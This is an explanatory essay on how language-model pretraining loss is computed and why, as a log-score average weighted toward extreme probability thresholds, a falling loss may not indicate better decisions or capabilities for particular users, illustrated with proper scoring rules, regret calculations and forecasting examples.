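# Why falling pretraining loss may not track decision-relevant capability

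## What pretraining loss measures and what people want to know from it

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts those tokens, so lower is better. The loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, and for years they have used it to compare training methods and forecast how strong the next model will be.

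Pretraining loss entered the debate about limits on AI in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published his company's loss curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Customers and regulators want to know what a model can do, not how well it predicts the next token, so a loss figure helps them only as far as it indicates what the model can do.

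### Scoring one sentence

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and the model starts from "I" and gives the following probabilities (invented here for the arithmetic) to each actual next word.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
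| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 8.52. Dividing by three tokens gives 2.84, and this average is the cross-entropy, which is the same thing as the pretraining loss. Its unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. In general:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all T tokens, of ln(probability of the actual token, given the text before it)

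Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 17.1. Spreading probability evenly over 17 candidate tokens at every step would give about the same loss as this model's. A chart of "log-perplexity" plots the loss itself.

The sum uses only the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Increasing that probability by the same ratio lowers the loss by the same amount, whatever the starting value. Doubling the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.04 would lower the loss by 0.23, and so would doubling the probability of "like" from 0.20 to 0.40.

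The number can also be read as a measure of compression. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. An ideal code uses −log₂(p) bits to store an event of probability p, so better prediction makes the file smaller. Using this model's probabilities, the three words after "I" could be stored in 12.3 bits.

### Tokens and bytes

The average above depends on the number of tokens, which depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "choc" and almost 1 to "olate", since hardly anything else could follow. The total is still 8.52, but dividing it by four tokens gives 2.13. The perplexity drops from 17.1 to 8.4, even though the model is no better at predicting the sentence.

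The usual remedy rests on an observation in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019): the total information in a text is the same however one cuts it up. So one can divide the total by something that does not vary with the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes (in English, a byte is about one letter or space). *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

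The three scored words take up 22 bytes with their spaces, and both tokenizers come out at 0.56 bits per byte.

Many papers call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it as "tokenization-agnostic". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) treats this as a mistake, because the tokenizer affects both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits the model spends on each token. The example left out the second effect by assuming that the model gave "olate" a probability of almost 1. A real model has to learn that, and some ways of splitting text may make it easier to learn than others. The objection seems right, but it has limited importance here because bits per byte compares each model together with its tokenizer, which is how people use them. Comparing raw loss per token across different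 tokenizers is worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may do this, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

People continue "I really like" in different ways, so the next word can't be predicted with certainty. If it were "you" three quarters of the time and "chocolate" one quarter, a perfect predictor, which gives exactly these probabilities, would still have an average loss of 0.56 nats. This is the entropy of the next word, the part of the loss that no model can remove. A model that gave each word a probability of one half would have an average loss of 0.69 nats. The excess loss, 0.13 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

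The split holds for any model and any text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states it as an exact identity:

expected loss = entropy of the next token given its context + average KL divergence

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that the first term depends only on the text, not on the model. The second term is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Training can therefore lower the loss on a fixed text only by reducing the second term.

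Developers observe only the sum of the floor and the excess, so they have to estimate the floor by fitting a curve to many models and extrapolating. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) did this on recent text and estimated a floor of 0.317 nats per byte. The best model it measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334. If the fit is right, only about 5% of that loss is excess. If the true floor is 0.300, the excess is twice as large. Such estimates can be very imprecise, as an earlier one shows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) suggested that the entropy of their web text might be about 1.7 nats per token, but warned that the figures behind this were highly uncertain. At their 4.3 characters per token, this is about 0.40 nats per character. DeepSeek's model already has a lower loss than that, though on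 different text.

Uncertainty about the floor matters for anyone reading a loss curve. If the fitted floor is correct, a model that improves from 0.340 to 0.334 nats per byte reduces its loss by less than 2% but its excess over the floor by more than a quarter. Kaplan and colleagues made the same point with a thought experiment in which adding random tokens to every text raises the loss by a constant that no model can reduce. They suggested that the distance from this noise floor would then be the more meaningful number, and that even a small decrease in that distance might go with a large gain in quality. The suggested link to quality is a conjecture about capability, and the identity does not support it.

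### From computing power to loss

Earlier studies had suggested that deep learning systems improve predictably as they grow. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), the same 2020 paper was the first to observe this systematically for language models. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided computing power well between model size and training, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cut loss by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. Their formula set no minimum loss above zero, but they noted that the trend had to level off eventually because language has entropy, meaning it is never fully predictable.

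Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E stands for the entropy of the text, the second term for the cost of having a finite model and the third for the cost of finite training. Compute C is roughly 6ND. If one chooses N and D so as to minimise the loss for a given C, both cost terms shrink as the same power of C, and the formula collapses into the version people usually quote:

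loss = floor + constant × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

This lets a developer forecast the loss before paying for the training run. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one such forecast. OpenAI fitted a curve of this shape to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss on company code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was highly accurate.

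OpenAI's forecast relied on small models that used the same methodology as the large one, and a new method can change the constants. There is also no agreed explanation of the power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* calls the reason for it unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. For example, the 2020 paper's law fitted its own data very well but gave poor guidance on how to divide compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, and traced part of the disagreement to the 2020 paper's use of one fixed training schedule for all its models.

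The formula also has no term for performance on tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and a quarter of the training data. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large test collection, and averaged 67.6% accuracy on 57 exam subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. This is evidence that lower loss and better answers go together. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and no better on two others. Kaplan and colleagues had written in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it.

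### The abilities people ask about

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training, chiefly fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results), shapes it to write code, solve problems and answer helpfully. Researchers then test the model on downstream tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems.

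Because any single test soon becomes too easy, some researchers combine many tests into a capability index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate each model's capability, each test's difficulty, and how quickly scores on each test rise with capability. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, from chance for models far below a test's difficulty to nearly 100% for models far above it. Fitting all these numbers together puts about 200 models on one scale, even if they never took the same tests. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues concede that a single number is an oversimplification and that tests rarely capture the complexities of real work.

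An index is closer than loss to what people want to know, but it is still a score rather than a decision-relevant capability, which is an ability whose presence or absence changes what a user, developer or regulator should do. One example is the ability to complete a software task that would take a skilled programmer a day. If a model can do this, a manager can hand the task over and check the result, but if it reliably completes most of the task and then breaks something, the manager may be better off without it. The evaluator METR tracks this sort of ability directly, by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

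People also want to know whether a model can give a novice real help with a weapon. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test for biological weapons in which novices work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and researchers measure how much access to the model raises the success rate. The result therefore depends on how well novices do without the model. It matters because some developers specify in advance which abilities of this kind would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and Open Philanthropy notes that such if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations.

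Five steps connect a loss figure to either of these abilities: scoring, averaging, task success, post-training and use. Scoring converts a probability into a penalty. The logarithm treats a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 the same as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, but someone choosing between two actions benefits only if the change moves the probability past the threshold at which they would choose differently.

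Pretraining loss averages these penalties over a body of text, very little of which concerns pathogens or debugging large programs. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, ran roughly parallel to loss on the training text, which is reassuring for broad categories. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures many domains separately, rather than assuming that what holds for one distribution of text carries over to others.

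Task success is hard to infer from loss for a different reason. When researchers measure loss, the model always predicts from the real preceding text. In a day-long programming task, it has to build on its own earlier output, including any mistakes, and it succeeds only if the finished program works.

Pretraining loss is measured before post-training, and Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Later improvements can have a large effect on capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 downloadable reasoning models and found that, among those whose base models had equal loss, ECI scores were about 6.9 points higher for each year later a model was released. This was roughly half the rate at which the best downloadable models improved overall.

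Use also covers everything around the model: the software that lets it run commands and check its work, the time it has, its safeguards and the person using it. A model may contain every fact a novice lacks and still be of little help if the novice cannot carry out the laboratory steps.

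## How a scoring rule weights different decision thresholds

Pretraining loss uses the logarithm to turn a probability into a penalty. Other scores use other formulas, and each formula weights some decisions more heavily than others. The weighting is easiest to see by starting with a single yes-or-no decision and then adding up many of them.

### One decision, one threshold

Suppose a company uses an AI system to answer customers' questions and can send any answer to a human reviewer before releasing it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) studies this kind of decision. If a review costs $20 and releasing a faulty answer costs $100, someone who knew in advance which answers were faulty would pay $20 to review each of those and nothing for the rest. Compared with this ideal, an unnecessary review wastes $20 and a missed fault wastes $80, or 0.2 and 0.8 in units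 of $100.

Let t be the penalty for acting when the event doesn't happen, and 1 − t the penalty for not acting when it does.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | t |
| Don't act | 1 − t | 0 |

If the event has probability p, acting costs (1 − p)t on average and not acting costs p(1 − t). Acting is better when

(1 − p)t < p(1 − t)

Cancelling −pt from both sides leaves t < p, so the decision threshold is t. The company should review an answer whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.2.

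But the company doesn't know p, so it uses a forecast x and acts if x is greater than t. Its cost is t if it acts and the event doesn't happen, 1 − t if it doesn't act and the event happens, and 0 otherwise. This cost is the elementary score of the forecast at threshold t.

The elementary score is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's true belief gives the best (lowest) expected score. For a forecaster who believes p, every report above t has an expected score of (1 − p)t, and every report at or below t has an expected score of p(1 − t). Reporting p always gives the smaller of the two. Reid and Williamson (2009) prove this in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*. But the score is not strictly proper, because other reports can do equally well. At a threshold of 0.2, forecasts of 0.21 and 0.99 lead to the same action and get the same score.

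The four outcomes of a real decision can have any losses, but Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, shows how to reduce them to the form in the table. The paper's example is Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella, because it is a nuisance to carry, and nothing without it. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so her choice affects only the other 3. Her avoidable losses are therefore 3 for getting wet and 2 for carrying the umbrella needlessly. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, and her threshold is 0.4. The sum, 5, is the stakes of the decision. It doesn't affect what Alice should do, but it matters when her decision is added to other people's.

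### Adding up many decisions

One forecast usually serves many decisions. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, give the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. Emergency services want to know much sooner, and the outlooks that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology sends them change from "nil" to "possible" at about 10%. To score a forecast for all its users at once, one can add up the elementary scores at every threshold, giving each threshold t some weight w(t) that isn't negative:

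score = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (elementary score at t) × w(t) dt

If the event happens, the users who suffer are those who didn't act, and their thresholds are at or above the forecast x. If it doesn't happen, the users who suffer are those who did act, and their thresholds are below x. So the score consists of two penalties:

S₁(x) = ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − t) w(t) dt, if the event happens

S₀(x) = ∫ from 0 to x of t w(t) dt, if it doesn't

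Any score built this way is proper, because an honest report gives the best expected score at each threshold and therefore the best weighted total. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, the score is strictly proper, because any false report leads to the wrong action for some users whose thresholds have positive weight.

More surprisingly, the reverse also holds. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of elementary scores. For smooth scores the argument takes a few lines. A forecaster who believes p and reports x expects a penalty of p S₁(x) + (1 − p) S₀(x). If the score is proper, this is lowest at x = p, so its slope there must be zero:

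p S₁′(p) + (1 − p) S₀′(p) = 0

Dividing by p(1 − p) and rearranging gives

S₀′(p)/p = −S₁′(p)/(1 − p)

This common value, which we call w(p), can't be negative, since under a proper score a higher forecast never increases the penalty when the event happens. Integrating S₀′(t) = t w(t) and S₁′(t) = −(1 − t) w(t) gives the two penalties above, apart from constants that don't affect any comparison.

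The equation also means that choosing how to penalise forecasts of events that happen leaves almost no freedom in penalising forecasts of events that don't. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, proves this without assuming that the penalties are continuous. Any penalty for one outcome that falls as the forecast probability of that outcome rises belongs to a proper score, and it determines the other penalty up to an added constant and the value at one endpoint.

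This way of looking at scores came from research on testing students. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill looked for marking schemes under which students who gave a probability for each possible answer could maximise their expected mark only by being honest. For questions with two possible answers, they found the exact condition a scheme must meet and a way to generate a practically endless number of them. Leonard Savage characterised proper scores using convex functions in 1971, and Mark Schervish generalised the integral form in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues extended it from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities such as wind speed in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015).

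### The weights behind three familiar scores

The Brier score, long a standard in weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It comes from giving every threshold a weight of 2:

S₁(x) = ∫ from x to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − x)²

S₀(x) = ∫ from 0 to x of 2t dt = x²

Some authors double the elementary score and give the Brier score a weight of 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies all the scores by it too, so only the shape of the weight function affects how forecasts rank.

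The log score has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)). In each integral, one factor of the weight cancels the cost of the mistake:

S₁(x) = ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ from x to 1 of (1/t) dt = −ln x

S₀(x) = ∫ from 0 to x of t/(t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ from 0 to x of 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − x)

The first of these is the penalty that pretraining loss averages over tokens. A quicker way to find the weight is to use Reid and Williamson's result that w(t) is minus the second derivative of the lowest expected penalty any forecaster could achieve for an event of probability t. For the log score, this lowest penalty is the entropy, −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t). Its second derivative is −1/(t(1 − t)), so w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)).

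Classification error is the share of cases in which the forecast is on the wrong side of one half. It results from putting all the weight on the single threshold t = 1/2. Either mistake has a decision loss of 1/2 there, so a weight of 2 makes each wrong classification count as 1. Accuracy on a yes-or-no test is one minus this error, so a change in a forecast affects accuracy only if the forecast crosses one half. Tammet and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they simulated four formulas for combining two reports about one question. At a threshold of 0.5, the four formulas had the same decision loss to four decimal places, but at 0.2 at least one of them had a loss of 0.182 per decision when the lowest achievable was 0.165.

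The table below gives the weights at several thresholds. It includes the spherical score, another proper score, whose weight Levinstein gives as (2t² − 2t + 1)^(−3/2). All three weight functions are symmetric around 0.5, so the weight at 0.99 is the same as at 0.01.

| Threshold | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 2 | 1.35 |
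| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

The log score gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. Its total weight between two thresholds is the difference in their log-odds, where the log-odds of a threshold t are ln(t/(1 − t)). The range from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore has about as much weight as the range from 0.5 to 0.91.

Because of these weights, if the event happens, the log score improves by the same amount when the forecast probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002 as when it rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Under the Brier score, the first rise lowers the penalty by 0.0002 and the second by 0.32, about 1,600 times as much.

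### What the weights assume about decisions

Suppose Alice doesn't yet know which decisions she will have to make about some event. According to Levinstein, the weight she should give to a threshold is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes she expects in such a decision. Frequent small decisions can therefore have the same weight as rare large ones. On this view, which scoring rule is best depends on the mix of decisions a person faces.

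The Brier score corresponds exactly to one such mix. Suppose someone will offer Alice a ticket that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn uniformly at random between $0 and $2. She should buy it if her probability for the event is more than half the price in dollars. Every threshold between 0 and 1 is then equally likely and the stakes are always $2, so the weight is 2 at every threshold.

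The log score suits someone whose important decisions mostly have thresholds near 0 or 1. Levinstein's example is the chance that a house will burn down in the next year. The owner would pay a good deal more for insurance if the chance were 0.01 than if it were 0.0001. But the log score is a poor fit for much smaller probabilities. Hardly any homeowner would act differently on a chance of one in a million than on one in ten million, yet if the house burns down, the log penalty is 2.3 higher for the second forecast, the same as the gap between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.01. For rain, Levinstein prefers something like the spherical score, since decisions about umbrellas and picnics mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

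The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score because using it implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", a value judgment he called unacceptable (Selten 1998, quoted in Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). He describes the weights correctly, but whether they are unacceptable depends on the decisions. For example, someone insuring against a rare disaster has good reason to care about small probabilities.

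The same paper gives a real example of the choice of score changing a ranking. Several institutions had forecast, one day ahead, whether the sun would produce a flare above a certain strength. On forecasts for 2016 and 2017, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184 and Trinity College Dublin had 0.193, so the Korean forecasts scored slightly better. On the log score, Dublin had 0.587 and the Korean agency had infinity. An infinite average means that the agency gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 at least once and was wrong, and one such forecast is enough. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so its loss stays finite, but a very confident mistake can still raise it a great deal.

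### The cost of acting on a wrong probability

Part of any average penalty is unavoidable, like the entropy of text, so judging a forecast requires its regret, the extra expected loss from acting on the forecast q instead of the true probability p.

At a single threshold, there is no regret if p and q are on the same side of t, since they lead to the same action. If t lies between them, the forecast leads to the wrong action. The regret is then the gap between the two expected costs, (1 − p)t and p(1 − t), and this gap is |t − p|. Adding up over all thresholds gives

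regret = ∫ between p and q of |t − p| w(t) dt

Only users whose thresholds lie between the true probability p and the forecast lose anything. Those with thresholds close to p lose little, because the two actions are almost equally good for them.

With the Brier weight of 2, the integral is (q − p)². With the log weight, suppose first that q is larger than p. The integrand splits into two simple fractions:

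(t − p)/(t(1 − t)) = (1 − p)/(1 − t) − p/t

Integrating from p to q gives

(1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p ln(p/q)

The same result holds when q is smaller than p. The result is the KL divergence from the true probability to the forecast, which is the excess loss. For a yes-or-no question, excess loss is therefore the total regret of all possible users, weighted as in the log score. If all the weight is at one half, the regret is 2|p − 1/2| when p and q fall on opposite sides of one half, and zero otherwise.

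In the earlier example of "I really like", the true probability of "you" was 0.75, the model's was 0.5 and the excess loss was 0.13 nats. All of that loss comes from imaginary users whose threshold for acting on "you" is between 0.5 and 0.75. Users with other thresholds would do just as well with this model as with a perfect one.

Tammet and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation where the right way to combine two reports was to multiply their odds. They calculated the excess log loss from averaging the reports instead, and separately added up the extra decision loss over all thresholds using the log weights. Both calculations gave 0.0891 bits per round.

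Reid and Williamson show that, for small errors, the regret is roughly the squared error times half the weight at p. The log score therefore counts a very small error near a probability of 0.01 about 25 times as heavily as an error of the same size near 0.5.

Rare events often don't dominate the log loss, even though the weight near zero is large, because the errors there are usually small in absolute terms. Forecasting 0.0001 for an event whose true probability is 0.001 is a tenfold underestimate, but its log regret is only 0.0014. Forecasting 0.45 for an event with a true probability of 0.55 has a regret of 0.0201, about 14 times as much. A tenfold overestimate of the same rare event, a forecast of 0.01, has a larger regret than the underestimate, at 0.0067.

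### Two models that swap places

Suppose two kinds of question come up equally often, and two models answer them as follows.

| | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of event | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Second kind of event | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Model A's estimate for the rare event is exactly right, but its estimate for the likelier event is below one half when the true probability is above it. Model B overestimates the probability of the rare event thirtyfold but is closer on the likelier one.

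Model A's log regret is 0 on the first kind and 0.0201 on the second. Model B's is 0.0260 and 0.0032. The Brier regrets are the squared errors, which are 0 and 0.0100 for A and 0.0008 and 0.0016 for B. Averaging over the two kinds gives the first two rows below. The last two rows give the average regret for users with one particular threshold.

| Average regret | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
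| Log score | 0.0100 | 0.0146 |
| Brier score | 0.0050 | 0.0012 |
| Decisions at threshold 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 |
| Decisions at threshold 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0 |

So A is better on the log score, and B is better on the Brier score by a factor of four. The regret formula shows why the scores disagree. At thresholds from 0.001 to 0.03, users of B act on the rare event when they shouldn't. From 0.45 to 0.51, users of A fail to act on the likelier event when they should. The two models have equal regret at all other thresholds, including those from 0.51 to 0.55, where both lead to the same mistake. The Brier score gives thresholds in both ranges the same weight, so B scores better because the first range is narrower and the mistakes there are smaller. The log score gives the first range so much more weight that B scores worse.

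Both scores are correct, but for different groups of users, and expressing the weights in dollars shows which group matters more. If the costs of a false alarm and a miss always add up to $10,000, then at a threshold of 0.01 a false alarm costs $100 and a miss costs $9,900. Acting on the rare event then costs $99.90 on average and not acting costs $9.90, so a user of model B loses an average of $90 by acting. At a threshold of 0.5, each mistake costs $5,000, and a user of model A loses an average of $500 on each question about the likelier event. Each kind of question arises half the time, so the average losses across all questions are $45 with B at the low threshold and $250 with A at the middle one.

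For a user who makes both kinds of decision equally often, B is clearly better. A is better only if low-threshold decisions are more than about five and a half times as frequent as the others, or have stakes that much higher. The log score gives the low threshold 25 times the weight of the other, while the Brier score weights them equally. The right weighting depends on the user's work, which neither formula takes into account.

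Suppose that B is last year's model and A is this year's. The entropy of the events, averaged over the two kinds, is 0.348 nats. Adding each model's regret gives a log loss of 0.3626 for the old model and 0.3581 for the new one, a fall of a little over 1%. But everyone with a threshold between 0.45 and 0.51 was better off with the old model. Someone who sees only the two loss figures can't tell, because many different combinations of changes across thresholds add up to the same fall. The risk that some users are worse off disappears only in special cases, such as when the new model is at least as good at every threshold and therefore scores at least as well under every proper rule.

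### When the choice of weights makes a difference

The true probability is the best forecast under every proper score because it has zero regret at every threshold. Real models are imperfect, so their scores depend on how heavily the scoring rule weights the thresholds where they have regret.

In *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, Brümmer and Doddington (2013) demonstrated this with software that decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. They converted the software's raw scores into probabilities with a formula that could only stretch and shift the scores. They fitted the formula on about 120 million scores and tested it on about 80 million trials. The test penalized errors at two strict thresholds, equivalent to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 if both answers are equally likely beforehand.

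The usual way to fit such a formula is to minimise log loss. Brümmer and Doddington compared this with the Brier score and an asymmetric score, and tried shifting the weight in all three towards high thresholds. At their best settings, both alternatives led to better decisions than log loss did. A formula with only two adjustable numbers couldn't be accurate at every threshold, so the weights determined where it would be accurate. Minimising log loss made it more accurate at lower thresholds, which the test didn't measure, and less accurate at the higher thresholds used in the test.

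This is good evidence that the weights can matter in practice, but Brümmer and Doddington warn that the result may not carry over to small datasets, other recognisers or other thresholds. They also think the log score's broad spread of weight helps to prevent overfitting, which would be an advantage when training larger models. A score that put even more weight on the extremes than the log score does performed very badly. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so it has far more room to be accurate at all thresholds at once. But it still has excess loss, and the log weights presumably influence where that excess remains.

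Someone who knows which thresholds matter can build a score around them. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes doing this by multiplying the regret at each threshold by a chosen factor. With a factor of 1 inside a band and 0 outside it, the score measures only the decisions in that band. Loveday and colleagues also recommend choosing a score according to the thresholds users care about, and plotting the average elementary score at every threshold to show where each forecast does well. For models A and B, this plot would show both bands at once.

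### From yes-or-no questions to tokens

The events so far have had two outcomes, but a language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of possible tokens. With more than two outcomes, a decision no longer depends on one threshold on one probability. But the log score lets us break a token prediction into a series of yes-or-no questions, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

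Suppose the word after "I really like" is "you" with probability 0.75, "chocolate" with probability 0.20 and "cheese" with probability 0.05, while a model gives them 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The first question is whether the word is "you". The true probability is 0.75 and the model's is 0.50, so the regret is 0.13 nats, as before. If the word isn't "you", the second question is whether it is "chocolate". The true probability is now 0.8 and the model's is 0.5, so the regret is 0.19 nats. The second question arises only a quarter of the time, so it adds 0.05 nats. The total is 0.18 nats, which equals the KL divergence between the two full distributions. The same procedure works for any number of tokens and any order of questions.

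Excess loss on text is therefore a sum of regrets over yes-or-no questions about tokens, with each question counted as often as it arises and the regret at decision threshold t weighted by 1/(t(1 − t)). Hardly anyone has to make the decisions behind these regrets, such as whether to act on the next word being "chocolate". A company deciding whether to release an answer needs the probability that the whole answer is faulty, which is not one of the events that the loss scores.

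## When a lower log loss guarantees better decisions

A fall in log loss can leave some users worse off, as models A and B showed. It benefits every user only if the two models are related in particular ways, which statisticians have identified for yes-or-no forecasts.

### Better at every threshold

One forecast dominates another if its average score is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. Ehm and colleagues point out that, since all these rules are weighted sums of elementary scores, it is enough to compare the two forecasts at each decision threshold. Their Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against the threshold. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, no user would do better with the other forecast. The curves are straight lines between the probabilities that the forecasters gave, so only finitely many points need to be checked.

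Dimitriadis and colleagues drew this diagram for the solar flare forecasts. The curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was below the Korean agency's, so NOAA's forecasts were better for any use. NOAA also had a better Brier score than the Royal Observatory of Belgium (0.144 against 0.172), a better log score (0.449 against 0.515) and fewer misclassified days (20.5% against 26.3%). But its curve was lower only "nearly throughout", so the three better averages didn't show that its forecasts were better for every user.

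If a new model has a lower log loss than the old one on the same events, users at some thresholds are better off. This doesn't establish dominance, because those gains can outweigh losses at other thresholds in the average. A higher log loss does rule dominance out, because a model that was better for everyone would have a lower average.

### Better information

The statistician David Blackwell considered one forecaster at least as informative as another if someone who saw only the first one's forecasts could imitate the second's by adding random noise. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) uses this idea to define what it means to be better informed. The idea works best for calibrated forecasters, whose "80%" events happen 80% of the time. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) explains that one calibrated forecaster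 is at least as informative as another exactly when its forecasts are at least as useful in every decision.

Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Carol correctly forecasts no chance of rain on one day in ten, and forecasts 56% on the others. Dan forecasts 30% on half of the days and 70% on the rest. Both are calibrated (apart from rounding), but neither could imitate the other. A user with a threshold of 0.1 loses an average of 0.04 a day with Carol and 0.05 with Dan. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses 0.20 with Carol and 0.15 with Dan. Dan has the slightly lower log loss, 0.611 against 0.618, but the first user does better with Carol.

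More information is always better for forecasters who use it perfectly. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves a result of this kind for a wide range of scores. A perfect predictor given a whole document therefore dominates one given only the last page. But real forecasters rarely use their information perfectly, and then even a large advantage in information may not help everyone who relies on the forecasts.

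Erin forecasts a 1% chance of rain on half of the days and a 99% chance on the others. It rains on 10% of the days when she forecasts 1% and on 90% of the days when she forecasts 99%. She knows far more about when it will rain than Frank, who forecasts 50% every day.

| | Erin | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.470 | 0.693 |
| Brier score | 0.098 | 0.250 |
| Average loss at threshold 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
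| Average loss at threshold 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Someone with a threshold of 0.05 should take precautions every day. Frank's forecast leads them to do so, but Erin's overconfident 1% leads them to do nothing on days when the chance of rain is 10%. This user loses twice as much with Erin's forecasts as with Frank's, even though Erin's log loss is a third lower. If Erin changed her two forecasts to 10% and 90%, they would be at least as good as Frank's for every user. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* describes the same problem: when forecasts are unreliable, we can't predict how a score will rank them, even if one forecaster is better informed.

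Some miscalibration doesn't do this kind of harm. Feng and colleagues describe a forecaster who is certain and right on 99% of days. On the other days, the forecaster gives 49% when the chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. This forecaster beats Frank in every decision, although Frank is calibrated.

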